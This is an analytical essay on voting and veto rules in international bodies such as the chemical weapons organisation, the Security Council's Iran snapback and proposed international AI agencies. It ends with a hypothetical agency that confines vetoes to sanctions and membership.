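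In June 2018, after Russian vetoes had ended the mandate of the Security Council's investigators of chemical attacks in Syria, the United Kingdom proposed that the convention's own secretariat identify those responsible. Russia argued that this went beyond the convention and intruded on the Security Council's work. The Conference adopted the proposal by 82 votes to 24, well over two-thirds. In April 2021 it suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. A two-thirds majority has therefore both extended an investigation over a permanent member's objection and imposed a fairly light penalty. Under Article XII, the Conference must bring cases of particular gravity to the Security Council, where the veto applies.

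The following table compares the rules for disputes about classification:

| Body | Easier rule | Stricter rule | Majority needed to choose the easier rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly | Majority of those voting | Two-thirds of those voting | Majority of those voting |
| IAEA Board | Majority of those voting | Two-thirds of those voting | Majority of those voting |
| Seabed Council | Majority of those voting | Two-thirds, with no chamber opposed, or consensus | The stricter one |
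| Chemical weapons Executive Council | 21 of 41 members | 28 of 41 members | 28 of 41 members |
| Security Council, if Part II of the San Francisco Statement applies | 9 of 15 members | 9 of 15 members, with no veto | 9 of 15 members, with no veto |

In the last two rows, a doubtful question falls under the stricter rule unless the majority needed for that rule agrees to the easier one. Insisting on the stricter rule takes 14 members in the chemical weapons body, but only one permanent member in the Security Council. The damage in the Security Council therefore came more from a single state's power to invoke the stricter rule than from the presumption in favour of that rule.

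A stricter presumption protects a minority that a simple majority could outvote. Suppose that 25 members of a 41-member body want to treat a proposal as procedural and 16 do not. If a simple majority decides, the 25 win and can pass the proposal with the same votes. Under the chemical weapons rule, they are three votes short, and the proposal fails. The simple-majority rule suits a body whose members fear deadlock more than being outvoted, which may be why the IAEA, whose penalties are mild, could use it.

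### The Iran snapback

In July 2015 all five permanent members accepted a limit on their veto close to what Baruch had wanted, but only for one country and for ten years. Iran had agreed with six powers to limit its nuclear programme, and resolution 2231 lifted the Council's sanctions in return. The Western governments needed a way to restore the sanctions without a Russian or Chinese veto if Iran broke the agreement.

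The negotiators solved this with a mechanism that diplomats called the snapback, in which the Council votes on keeping sanctions lifted rather than on restoring them. According to UN News (2025), any participant in the agreement can notify the Council of what it considers "significant non-performance". Within 30 days the Council must vote on a resolution "to continue in effect the terminations" of the earlier sanctions. If the Council does not adopt it, the sanctions return. A permanent member that wants the sanctions back can therefore veto the resolution, and no other member can use a veto to stop their return.

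The United States was the first to try to use the snapback procedure in resolution 2231, in August 2020, two years after it had left the Iran nuclear agreement. It claimed that it was still a participant for this purpose because the resolution listed it as one. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members disagreed. Indonesia, which held the presidency, said it was not in a position to take further action, and the Council never voted. The United States announced in September that the UN sanctions on Iran had returned, but few governments accepted this, and the next administration withdrew the claim in 2021.

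The negotiators had removed the veto without providing a way to decide who counted as a participant. The Council's presidents settled that question in practice by taking no action, which is a weak basis for a mechanism meant to be automatic. The resolution's text appeared to favor the Americans, but their lack of support mattered more.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which had stayed in the agreement, had a much stronger claim when they notified the Council on 28 August 2025. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for continued relief on 19 September, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. The resolution needed nine votes and got four, so it would have failed even if no member had a veto.

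Reversing the question still decided the outcome. If the same nine members had instead voted for a resolution imposing sanctions, they would have had exactly enough votes, but China and Russia could have vetoed it. But the snapback's most controversial feature remains untested. Formally, France, the United Kingdom or the United States could have restored the sanctions alone, against the wishes of all fourteen other members. Nobody knows whether the others would have obeyed sanctions restored that way.

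Russia raised a point of order before the vote, claiming that there were no legal, political or procedural grounds for using the mechanism. China warned of "major discrepancies" among the parties about whether the three governments had invoked it properly. The British delegate replied that the resolution required only a notification by a participant. The wording supports her, since the test is what the notifying state "believes" and nobody else has to agree. That made the mechanism hard to block, but it meant that no court or independent body ever decided whether the notification was valid.

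On 26 September China and Russia tried to extend resolution 2231 for six months. The attempt failed by four votes to nine, with two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The 30-day period ended the next day and, in the Western view, six earlier resolutions came back into force.

China, Russia and Iran reject this view and say that resolution 2231 simply expired. The three European governments answer that only the paragraphs suspending the sanctions expired (Security Council Report, 2026). Some states have acted on the European view. According to a United Nations transcript, a French delegate told the Council in March 2026 that countries from several regions had begun sending the sanctions committee requests and notices about exemptions.

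China and Russia could still obstruct the sanctions committee and veto the renewal of its expert panel. This was because the 2015 negotiators had reversed the vote on the sanctions, so that a veto could not block their return, but had not reversed the votes on the people needed to supervise them.

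## What proposals for an AI agency say about voting, 2023–2026

Detailed proposals for an international AI agency began to appear in 2023, and the early ones dealt mainly with what an agency should do. A draft treaty of November 2025 has much more detailed voting clauses, which would let either the United States or China block nearly every decision. A rival plan would allocate votes by investment and give the United States a majority on its own. Governments have meanwhile set up bodies for research, discussion and technical cooperation.

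### The 2023 proposals

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, sorted the possible work of international bodies into four models. A commission would build expert agreement about risks, a collaborative would widen access to advanced systems, and a research project would bring safety scientists together. The fourth, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, comes closest to an agency with authority over states. It would set international standards, help countries apply them and "possibly" monitor compliance.

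How members of an AI agency should vote depends heavily on whether the agency monitors compliance. An agency that only adopts standards can copy ICAO's two-thirds rule. If it also judges compliance, it will sometimes have to accuse a particular state, as the IAEA's Board does.

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a more specific design the same year, in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Their International AI Organization would certify countries and leave each country to regulate its own companies. Members would refuse imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries specialised chips.

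Refusing a certificate would be a technical finding that led to a trade ban, so the country concerned could call it a sanction. Trager and colleagues reduce this problem by leaving the trade measures to national law, so that the organisation never has to vote on them. But they also suggest that a country might have to adopt such measures to keep its own certificate, which would tie certification to sanctions again.

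### Two vetoes in the superintelligence treaty

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation, drafted a complete treaty with a commentary. They want governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, and define it as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

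The treaty would limit the computation used to train an AI system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than developers used for models near the state of the art in mid-2025. Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval.

An Executive Council would govern the treaty, with the United States and China as its only initial members. A Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General would do the daily work. All "proactive" Council decisions need consensus, and each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions:

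| Decision | Who takes it | What one Council member can do |
|---|---|---|
| Set policy, adopt the budget, appoint the Director-General | Council | Block it |
| Approve a challenge inspection | Council | Block it |
| Change technical definitions or safeguards | Technical body | Veto it |
| Change a training limit urgently | Director-General | End the change after thirty days |
| Approve training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors | Refuse, if it is the United States or China |
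| Pause a training run that shows worrying capabilities | Technical body | Veto the pause |

The proposal gives the power to refuse training to the United States and China by name. A British or Indian project of this size would need written permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. A state that later joined the Council would not get this power.

If the Council can't agree, the existing rule stays in place. This suits the proposal's main purpose, because the treaty starts with a ban and either country can keep the ban in force by refusing to relax it.

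The same rule could also stop the agency from acting when it needs to. As Article III is worded, the United States or China could block a challenge inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes to stop it. Either country could also veto an order to pause training by one of its own companies. Scher and colleagues rely partly on other checks, since each country would keep using its satellites and intelligence services, and inspectors would already have access to the declared data centres.

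A fixed training limit also becomes weaker as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third every year. After two years at that rate, a run at the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what originally took 9 × 10²⁴, more than twice their figure for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. The treaty would ban the research behind such gains, but if some of it continued, the technical body would have to lower the limit, and one Council member could stop it from doing so permanently.

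If inaction would pose a security risk, the Director-General could immediately change the training limits, the permitted size of unmonitored chip clusters or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would last thirty days and then need the Council's approval. This is the closest Article III comes to a classification rule, because the Director-General would apparently decide which changes were urgent.

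It is unclear whether a Council member could use its general veto during those thirty days. If it could, an urgent change would last only until a member objected. The wording suggests that it could not, since urgent changes "remain in effect for thirty days". But according to the proposal's commentary, the technical body's rapid decisions must survive a veto by any Council member, and the proposal does not specify when that veto may come. A country that disliked an urgent change could therefore raise a version of the preliminary question by arguing that the change was not really urgent and so was open to veto from the start.

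Except on urgent changes, a Council member would have little reason to argue about how a question is classified, because it can block the Council's decisions by withholding consensus and the technical body's decisions by vetoing them. The draft mostly avoids the double veto by making the ordinary veto apply to almost every decision.

Scher and colleagues also use numerical limits to prevent disputes about meaning. Their precedent is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. They add a presumption that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence. Unlike Baruch's test of "wilful" interference, this does not require proof of the developer's intent.

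Numerical limits are less useful for restricted research, because its boundaries have to be described in words. The Director-General could also exempt activities he or she considered safe, even above the 10²⁴ limit, but any Council member could veto the exemption. Article I commits the parties to a process for resolving other disputes, which is meant to reduce unnecessary "Protective Actions" against suspected violators.

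### Votes in proportion to investment

Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, has explored a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. Its paper *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* uses Intelsat as the model. The United States and its partners created Intelsat in 1964 to run a global satellite network, and members voted according to their shares.

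A small group of democratic countries would found the AGI project, and frontier training outside it would be illegal. Every country with more than 1 per cent of the investment would have a board seat. Votes would be allocated according to equity, and the United States would hold 52 per cent.

With that share, the United States could pass or block anything that needed a simple majority, so it would not need a formal veto. For a decision that needed two-thirds, it would need about 15 more percentage points from other members. The other members, with 48 per cent between them, could pass nothing without it under either rule. This is hard to reconcile with the plan's aim of preventing any one country from controlling superintelligence. The plan therefore also divides physical control of the computers and the trained models among the members, which might restrain the United States more than the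 votes would.

Intelsat itself gave its largest member less power than this. Under the interim agreement of 1964, the American company Comsat began with about 61 per cent of the votes, but important decisions needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped each governor on the board at 40 per cent of the votes, and substantive decisions normally needed at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes between them.

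Under the permanent agreement, if the governors disagreed about whether a question was procedural or substantive, the chairman decided, and two-thirds of the governors present and voting could overrule him. Each governor had one vote on this, whatever his country's share, so the largest investor could not use its shares to choose the voting rule. An AI agency that copied Intelsat's weighted voting would benefit from copying this clause too.

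Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* leaves membership, voting shares and enforcement to future work. It does not claim that Intelsat is clearly a better model than CERN, the European physics laboratory, or the Manhattan Project. Enforcement may be the hardest part to design, because China would not be among the democratic founders and the project's voting rules cannot bind a country outside it.

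### The proposers' arguments about vetoes

Scher and colleagues defend the two vetoes mainly on grounds of power. They think no agreement can work unless both the United States and China join, and that other strong states, including the remaining permanent members of the Security Council, will join only if it serves their security and economic interests. They also expect a small Council to react faster, because fewer governments have to agree before it changes a rule.

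The argument about speed is strongest for a Council of two. The paper anticipates that other powerful states may join, and each would bring another veto. It also predicts that China will assume the United States is hiding chips and that the United States will assume the same about China. This distrust explains why neither would let the other outvote it, but it also makes consensus on a challenge inspection harder to imagine.

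Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* describes the general trade-off between unanimity and majority voting. Unanimity protects states from exploitation by a majority, which makes them more willing to join and comply, but it slows decisions. Majority voting makes decisions easier to reach. Security organisations tend to use unanimity, while most UN agencies use majority voting. International technical unions had begun to use majority voting by the early twentieth century.

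The case against great-power control mostly concerns the countries without a vote. Under the superintelligence treaty, they would have to register their larger chip clusters, admit inspectors and obey the training limits. The Council could invite some of them to its discussions and show them sensitive information, but they would not take part in its decisions. UN Secretary-General António Guterres rejected arrangements of this kind in July 2026, saying that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he said that every nation needed a seat at the table. This is an argument for wider membership, but it does not by itself rule out a veto, because a body can give every country a vote and still let some block decisions.

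### The bodies that governments have created

Guterres was speaking in Shanghai at the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, and eight more joined soon after. Of these 37 countries, only China and Russia are permanent members of the Security Council.

SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, reports in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* that WAICO's Council takes decisions and its Secretariat carries them out. The Council can admit observers and create subsidiary bodies, and the organisation is open to any state. SESEC does not mention a veto or say what majority the Council needs. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, refers to a vision of "extensive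 consultation", which suggests a preference for consensus but is not a voting rule.

WAICO's three priorities are building AI capacity in developing countries, matching suppliers with users, and supporting the UN's work on AI. They do not include inspection or sanctions. SESEC notes that most members have limited technology of their own, and asks whether the open structure will lead to real pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese-led standards. If members rely on China for models and training, China's influence may not depend much on how the Council votes.

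The General Assembly created two UN bodies by resolution 79/325 in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews existing research and issues an annual report, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and others. Neither can impose obligations on a state. The UN's draft *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (July 2025) limited both to non-military uses of AI.

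The most revealing vote so far was on the panel's membership. On 12 February 2026, the Assembly appointed the forty experts the Secretary-General had recommended. The United States asked for a recorded vote, according to *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, published by UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to two. Only the United States, which has no veto in the Assembly, and Paraguay voted against it.

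The following table compares the main proposals and bodies. A dash means that there is no rule to report.

| | Standards | Inspection | Sanctions | Membership | Classification rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | International minimum for national rules | The organisation certifies countries | Members restrict trade under their own laws | – | – |
| Scher and colleagues | Technical body decides, with American and Chinese vetoes | Consensus for challenge inspections | Members use their own diplomatic, economic and other means | Consensus to enlarge the Council | Director-General apparently judges urgency |
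| Forethought | Board votes by equity | – | – | Board seat for more than 1% of the investment | None stated, but Intelsat's chairman decided |
| WAICO | Council decides, majority unknown | Not a stated priority | Not a stated priority | Open to any state | – |
| UN panel and Dialogue | Advice and discussion only | None | None | Assembly appoints the panel | The Assembly's own, by simple majority |

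### Official positions in December 2026

On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted independent oversight, credible ways to evaluate powerful systems, and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that countries could begin by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements.

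He took the proposal to the Security Council the next day. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he called for common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods of verifying risks, and said that the companies building these systems must be accountable. In the reports of both speeches, he does not say which body would decide or by what majority. He also warned about AI in targeting and in the control of nuclear weapons. A framework covering these uses would go beyond the non-military limit in the draft terms for the panel and the Dialogue, and include subjects on which the permanent members are least likely to accept a majority decision.

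The United States has opposed giving an international body this kind of authority. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In February 2026 the United States objected that even the scientific panel, which can only advise, exceeded the UN's mandate. American consent to binding inspections therefore seems unlikely, though US objections to a treaty that gave it a veto would differ from its objections to a UN body where it could be outvoted.

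In a white paper described in TRT World's *China calls for global AI body, greater Global South representation*, China's government called for a global AI cooperation organisation and for the UN to lead AI governance. In November 2026 China became the first country to ratify the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) agreement. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said WAICO had 38 founding members and would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South (Cao and Sun, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). None of these statements commits China to admit foreign inspectors to its data centres or to accept a majority decision against one of its own developers.

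## Confining vetoes to sanctions and membership in an AI agency

An AI agency could let the United States and China each veto sanctions and membership decisions, but set technical standards by ordinary majority. This would give each country less power than the general veto in the superintelligence treaty, but more than its single vote in the General Assembly. None of the main proposals of 2023 to 2026 divides votes this way, so the agency discussed here is hypothetical. The laws, treaties and past votes cited are real, but the judgments about how the agency would work are inferences.

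### Sorting the agency's decisions

Such an agency would take at least eight kinds of decision, and few of them clearly belong to one class:

| Decision | Class | Source of doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Write testing standards | Technical | A law may reward or require conformity |
| Set computing thresholds | Arguable | A number can trigger duties, fines or export controls |
| Accredit auditors | Arguable | The criteria can exclude one country's auditors |
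| Open an inspection | Technical if routine, arguable if based on suspicion | It may lead to a penalty |
| Find a violation | Arguable | It is a finding of fact, but also an accusation |
| Impose sanctions | Coercive | None |
| Admit or expel members | Expulsion is coercive, admission is political | None, if the treaty names both |
| Amend the treaty | Neither | An amendment could abolish the vetoes |

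A testing standard specifies how to measure something, such as how often a model helps a user write malicious code. The work is technical, but a law can give it legal consequences. The EU's AI Act presumes that high-risk AI systems meet its requirements if they conform to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that these bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. This was one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, so technical committees helped delay legal duties by not finishing their work on time.

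Computing thresholds are harder to classify. Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission), a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The model then counts as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties. The Commission can itself change this threshold. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million.

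American export controls also depend on technical figures. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), a score for computing speed. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for exports to China with case-by-case review, but only for chips below 21,000 TPP and below a limit on memory bandwidth.

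In November 2026 the United States added a limit on remote access. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or certain other places, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. About 570 chips at January's ceiling would reach that total. Data centres that share work as a single system count together, so the definition of a "linked" data centre can matter as much as the TPP limit.

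The European threshold applies to any provider, while the American limit on remote access applies only to customers from named places. Both rules contain a technical figure, but the American one is much closer to a sanction, so an agency cannot classify a proposal by checking whether it contains such a figure.

Accreditation raises the same difficulty. Under the January rule, an independent laboratory must test samples from each shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the transaction, which are ordinary technical criteria. But it must also have its headquarters in the United States, and no company based in China may control it. The majority on an international board could adopt a similar nationality rule and describe it as a way to protect impartiality.

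Inspections and findings can lead to punishment even when their methods are technical, so a government facing an inspection could repeat the great powers' chain-of-events argument of 1945. Scheduled visits to every declared data centre are hard to describe as coercive, but an inspection prompted by an allegation against one country is easier to describe that way.

Votes on findings of fact can also be close. In July 2020 the chemical weapons Executive Council adopted a decision on Syria's possession and use of chemical weapons by 29 votes to 3, with nine abstentions, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The decision needed 28 votes to pass.

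The treaty can avoid some disputes about membership by leaving the board nothing to decide. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII* provides that no party can lose its membership, so nobody votes on expulsion. A member whose unpaid contributions equal two years' dues automatically loses its vote, unless the Conference of all parties accepts that the member could not avoid falling behind. Because the suspension is automatic, nobody has to argue about whether it is a sanction, a membership decision or routine administration.

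If nine members of the board could amend the treaty, they could abolish the vetoes and then impose sanctions. The simplest solution is to take the power to amend the treaty away from the board and require both veto holders to ratify any change to the voting clauses.

### A threshold with eleven votes

Suppose that the agency has a board of fifteen members, each with one vote, and that every decision needs nine votes. The United States and China can each veto only decisions on sanctions and membership. The treaty requires developers to submit any model trained above a computing threshold for testing. If a developer fails to submit such a model, chip exports to it stop automatically.

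The board votes on lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵. Eleven members vote in favour, including the United States. China votes against, and three members abstain. China says that the proposal is a sanction and that its vote is therefore a veto.

China has a reasonable argument. The vote on the threshold is the last decision before chip exports end, so it is the only point where China's veto could have any effect. If the veto does not apply to that vote, a majority can cut off chips by setting the threshold, and the veto over sanctions protects China only from penalties that the board imposes openly.

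The other side can reply that the threshold applies in every country and does not punish anyone for past conduct. A developer can keep its chips by submitting its model for testing. This is probably the better view, but under the treaty the board cannot tighten the standard without extending the penalty.

A rule that applies everywhere may also be less neutral than it seems. According to a speaker in a United Nations transcript, the United States had roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, and China had another 15 per cent. Almost any strict threshold would therefore mainly affect developers in those two countries.

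If a threshold were classified by everything that follows from it, including penalties under members' own laws, its classification could change whenever those laws did. In January 2025 a United States rule extended export controls to some model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). In May the government announced that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally withdrew most of the rule, including the control on weights. An agency standard that referred to the same models might have counted as a sanction in January 2025 and as a technical matter in June 2025.

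A country with a veto could also exploit this approach by passing a law that stops chip exports above the agency's threshold, then arguing that the law had made the threshold a sanction and given the country a veto over it. The treaty should therefore count only the penalties prescribed in its own text. This rule does not help the majority in the invented case, because the treaty itself ends exports automatically.

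### The result under each classification rule

A classification rule should stop a veto holder from blocking a genuine standard and also stop a majority from passing a sanction under another name, so it needs a second test case.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses AI chips with built-in mechanisms that enforce internationally agreed rules, and considers letting states vote on updates to those rules. A group with enough votes could then slow down a type of chip used mainly by one country, perhaps to force that country to share its technology. Suppose that nine members of the hypothetical board propose a rule that would slow down a Chinese chip, and call it a safety standard. China votes against it, and five members abstain.

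If every member votes on the classification as it voted on the proposal, the results are as follows:

| Who decides that a proposal is technical | Threshold, 11–1–3 | Disguised sanction, 9–1–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nine members, including both veto holders | Fails | Fails |
| A simple majority of those voting | Passes | Passes |
| Two-thirds of the whole board (10) | Passes | Fails |
| Three-quarters of the whole board (12) | Fails | Fails |
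| The chair, unless nine members overrule | Passes | Passes |
| A legal panel, unless twelve members overrule | Depends on the panel | Depends on the panel |

If veto holders must consent to the classification, China could block the threshold with two negative votes, as the Soviet Union blocked the Czechoslovak committee in 1948. The United States could do the same to a standard that its companies disliked. Each government would nominally have a narrow veto, but could extend it to thresholds, auditors and inspections by calling them sanctions.

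Classifying measures by simple majority has the opposite defect, because it lets a measure's supporters avoid a veto. The board needs nine votes to pass anything, and nine is also a majority of its fifteen members, so any group large enough to adopt a disguised sanction can also classify it as technical. China's veto would protect China only if some of those supporters admitted that the measure was a sanction.

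The majority needed for classification must therefore be higher than the nine votes needed to pass a proposal, but a single veto holder must not be able to block the classification. On this board, a ten-vote threshold would separate the two test cases correctly, but partly by luck, because a vote count measures support for a proposal rather than what the proposal does. A disguised sanction with eleven supporters would pass, and a sound standard with nine would fail if China objected to its classification.

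How abstentions are counted can decide the outcome. Eleven votes are more than two-thirds of the whole board but less than three-quarters. If only votes for and against count, eleven to one is 92 per cent and meets both requirements. A member that abstains to stay out of a quarrel between Washington and Beijing would in effect help the objector if the majority is measured against the whole board, but would have no effect if only votes for and against count.

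Drafters who wanted a higher majority in doubtful cases could accidentally create a double veto by copying the chemical weapons treaty. That treaty requires the same majority for doubtful cases as for matters of substance, which works because none of its members has a veto. In the invented agency, sanctions require nine votes and can be vetoed, so the same wording would let China veto the decision that a proposal was technical.

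The seabed treaty shows that a double veto can arise even without named veto holders. According to the United Nations' *Section 4. The Authority*, a disputed question stays in the class of decisions that require consensus unless there is consensus to move it. Any member of the Seabed Council could therefore block the reclassification and then the proposal itself. The AI treaty should set the number of votes needed to classify a question, such as ten, and state that no veto applies to that decision.

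The treaty should also set the number, rather than leaving it to rules that the board writes for itself. The World Heritage Convention requires a two-thirds majority for its committee's decisions. According to a record published by InforMEA, a database of environmental treaties, the committee's legal adviser explained that this requirement covered substantive questions. But the committee's own rules let a simple majority decide whether a question was substantive, so the protection in the treaty depended on a weaker rule outside it.

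Under a rule like the Security Council's rule 30, the chair's ruling stands unless nine members vote to overrule it. If the chair rules that the threshold is technical, China has only one of the nine votes it needs to overturn the ruling. If the chair rules that it is a sanction, the proposal's eleven supporters can overturn the ruling, provided that no veto applies to the challenge. The chair's ruling therefore doesn't affect the outcome if members vote on the classification as they voted on the proposal.

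The chair has real power when members support a proposal but doubt that it is technical. Suppose that three of the threshold's eleven supporters agree with China that it is a sanction, and the three abstainers still abstain. That leaves eight members calling it technical and four calling it a sanction, too few on either side to overrule the chair. The chair could then decide the matter alone, even if the chair's government has a strong interest in the result.

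A legal panel is the only option that examines the proposal itself, but it works only if overruling it is difficult. If nine votes were enough, the nine supporters of the disguised sanction could ignore its opinion. Requiring twelve would prevent both them and the eleven supporters of the threshold from overruling it. The panel might still get the threshold wrong, since China's argument about automatic exports is serious.

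The panel also needs members whom both sides accept. If nine board members could appoint them, the majority would choose its own judges. If each appointment needed the consent of both veto holders, either could keep the panel empty by refusing. The treaty could name the first members and several reserves, and let the remaining panel members fill later vacancies from a list that all governments can add to. This would make the panel hard to capture, but hard to correct if it behaved badly.

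The International Seabed Authority provides a precedent for seeking legal advice before a vote. If a quarter of its members ask, its Assembly must request an advisory opinion on whether a proposal complies with the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and must postpone the vote until it receives the opinion. A quarter of the hypothetical board would be four members, so China would need the three abstainers to join its request. Letting a veto holder refer its own case to the panel would be fairer, because the panel would be interpreting that member's veto.

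But postponing the vote rewards a government that only wants delay. The seabed convention has a better timetable for proposals that need consensus. The president of the Seabed Authority's Council has fourteen days to find out whether anyone objects, then three days to convene a conciliation committee, which has another fourteen to report. An AI panel could have the same thirty-one days. Meanwhile, the new threshold could apply for testing, and the end to chip exports could wait until the panel rules.

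### Drafting remedies

The General Assembly's 1949 list named procedural decisions, so everything it omitted remained open to dispute or veto. An AI treaty should instead list every decision that a veto can block and leave the rest to the majority. If that list contained only orders to stop supplying chips to a named country or developer, no country could veto the threshold, and it would pass. China would still object to the automatic penalty, but it would have to do so before ratifying the treaty.

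A closed list can become outdated. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that cloud computing allowed customers to reach advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. If the treaty's list had covered only chip exports, a majority could have cut off remote access and no member could have vetoed the decision. The entry should therefore describe the effect, such as withholding chips, computing power or related services from a named target. Broader wording protects the veto holders better but gives the panel more to interpret.

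Separate organs would remove the need to vote on whether a proposal is subject to veto. A technical committee could set thresholds by majority, and a political board could impose sanctions subject to the vetoes. Wolfrum (1995) describes a related arrangement in the Seabed Authority, where many questions require one organ to propose a decision and another to take it. If the AI committee tried to impose a sanction, members could object that it had exceeded its powers. A legal panel can decide that more easily than whether a threshold is "really" technical.

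California divides the work differently. Its law on advanced AI, SB 53, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The National Law Review reports that the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year but can only recommend changes. This prevents officials from extending legal duties by changing a definition, but it also makes updates slower. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may later pose significant catastrophic risks and require more legislation.

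Separate organs work less well if they share a budget or appoint each other's members. A veto holder that cannot block a threshold could instead refuse to fill seats on the technical committee, much as China and Russia obstructed the panel of experts on Iran. Appointments to the committee should therefore follow the majority rule, or sitting members should stay until their successors are appointed.

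The most direct remedy for the invented case is to vote on the standard and its penalty separately. The board would adopt the threshold by eleven votes to one. If a developer then refused testing, the board would hold a second vote on stopping its chip supplies. China could veto that decision, so it would no longer have a reason to call the threshold a sanction.

The drawback is that developers in either veto-holding country might never face a penalty. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), which compares nuclear non-proliferation, ethics review of research and export controls, concludes that automatic consequences work better than discretionary ones. The comparison is only suggestive, since export controls often rely on discretion, as in the case-by-case review of chips for China. Still, a developer will take a threshold less seriously if it expects its own government to veto the penalty.

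A compromise would keep the automatic penalty but limit how far the majority can move the threshold. The treaty could let the majority set any value between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations and require both veto holders to agree to anything outside that range. When it ratified the treaty, each government would know the strictest rule it could face. The proposal in the invented case would pass, because it is exactly at the lower limit.

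Any fixed range will eventually become outdated. The AI Act requires the Commission to revise its threshold when necessary in light of "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". An AI treaty could let the technical committee adjust the range each year by a published formula, but members would argue about the formula's inputs. A review every two years would be cruder and easier to understand, but either veto holder could use it to keep the old range.

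Opt-outs work less well for AI than for aviation, where a country can file a difference and keep its own practice. If China opted out of the threshold, its developers could keep training models without the agency's tests, and other countries would still face the risks the tests were meant to find. If members responded by cutting off chips, China would face the same penalty it had objected to. An opt-out is more useful for reporting formats or testing methods, where a country can reach the same result in another way.

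Sanctions could be made possible without permanently depriving anyone of a veto if they began by default and needed a vote to continue. After an independent finding that a developer had evaded testing, chip exports might stop for thirty days unless nine members voted to resume them. Extending the halt would then need nine votes and no veto, so China could block an extension but could not prevent the first thirty days alone.

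The 1982 seabed convention set a similar time limit on emergency environmental orders. A three-quarters majority of the Council could issue an order, but it expired after thirty days unless the Council confirmed it by consensus. Under the 1994 agreement, reproduced by ChanRobles Virtual Law Library, the paragraph containing that limit no longer applies. Scher and colleagues would give their Director-General a similar thirty-day power to change rules. An AI treaty would also have to prevent the board from starting a new thirty-day period on the same facts, because twelve consecutive periods could amount to almost a year of sanctions.

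### Refusal, departure and weak standards

The United States and China may refuse to join an agency that gives them such a narrow veto. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* predicts that major states will seek enough votes to block any new rule on their own, which would amount to a veto over standards as well. On the invented board, this would take seven of the fifteen votes, leaving eight when nine are needed to pass a rule.

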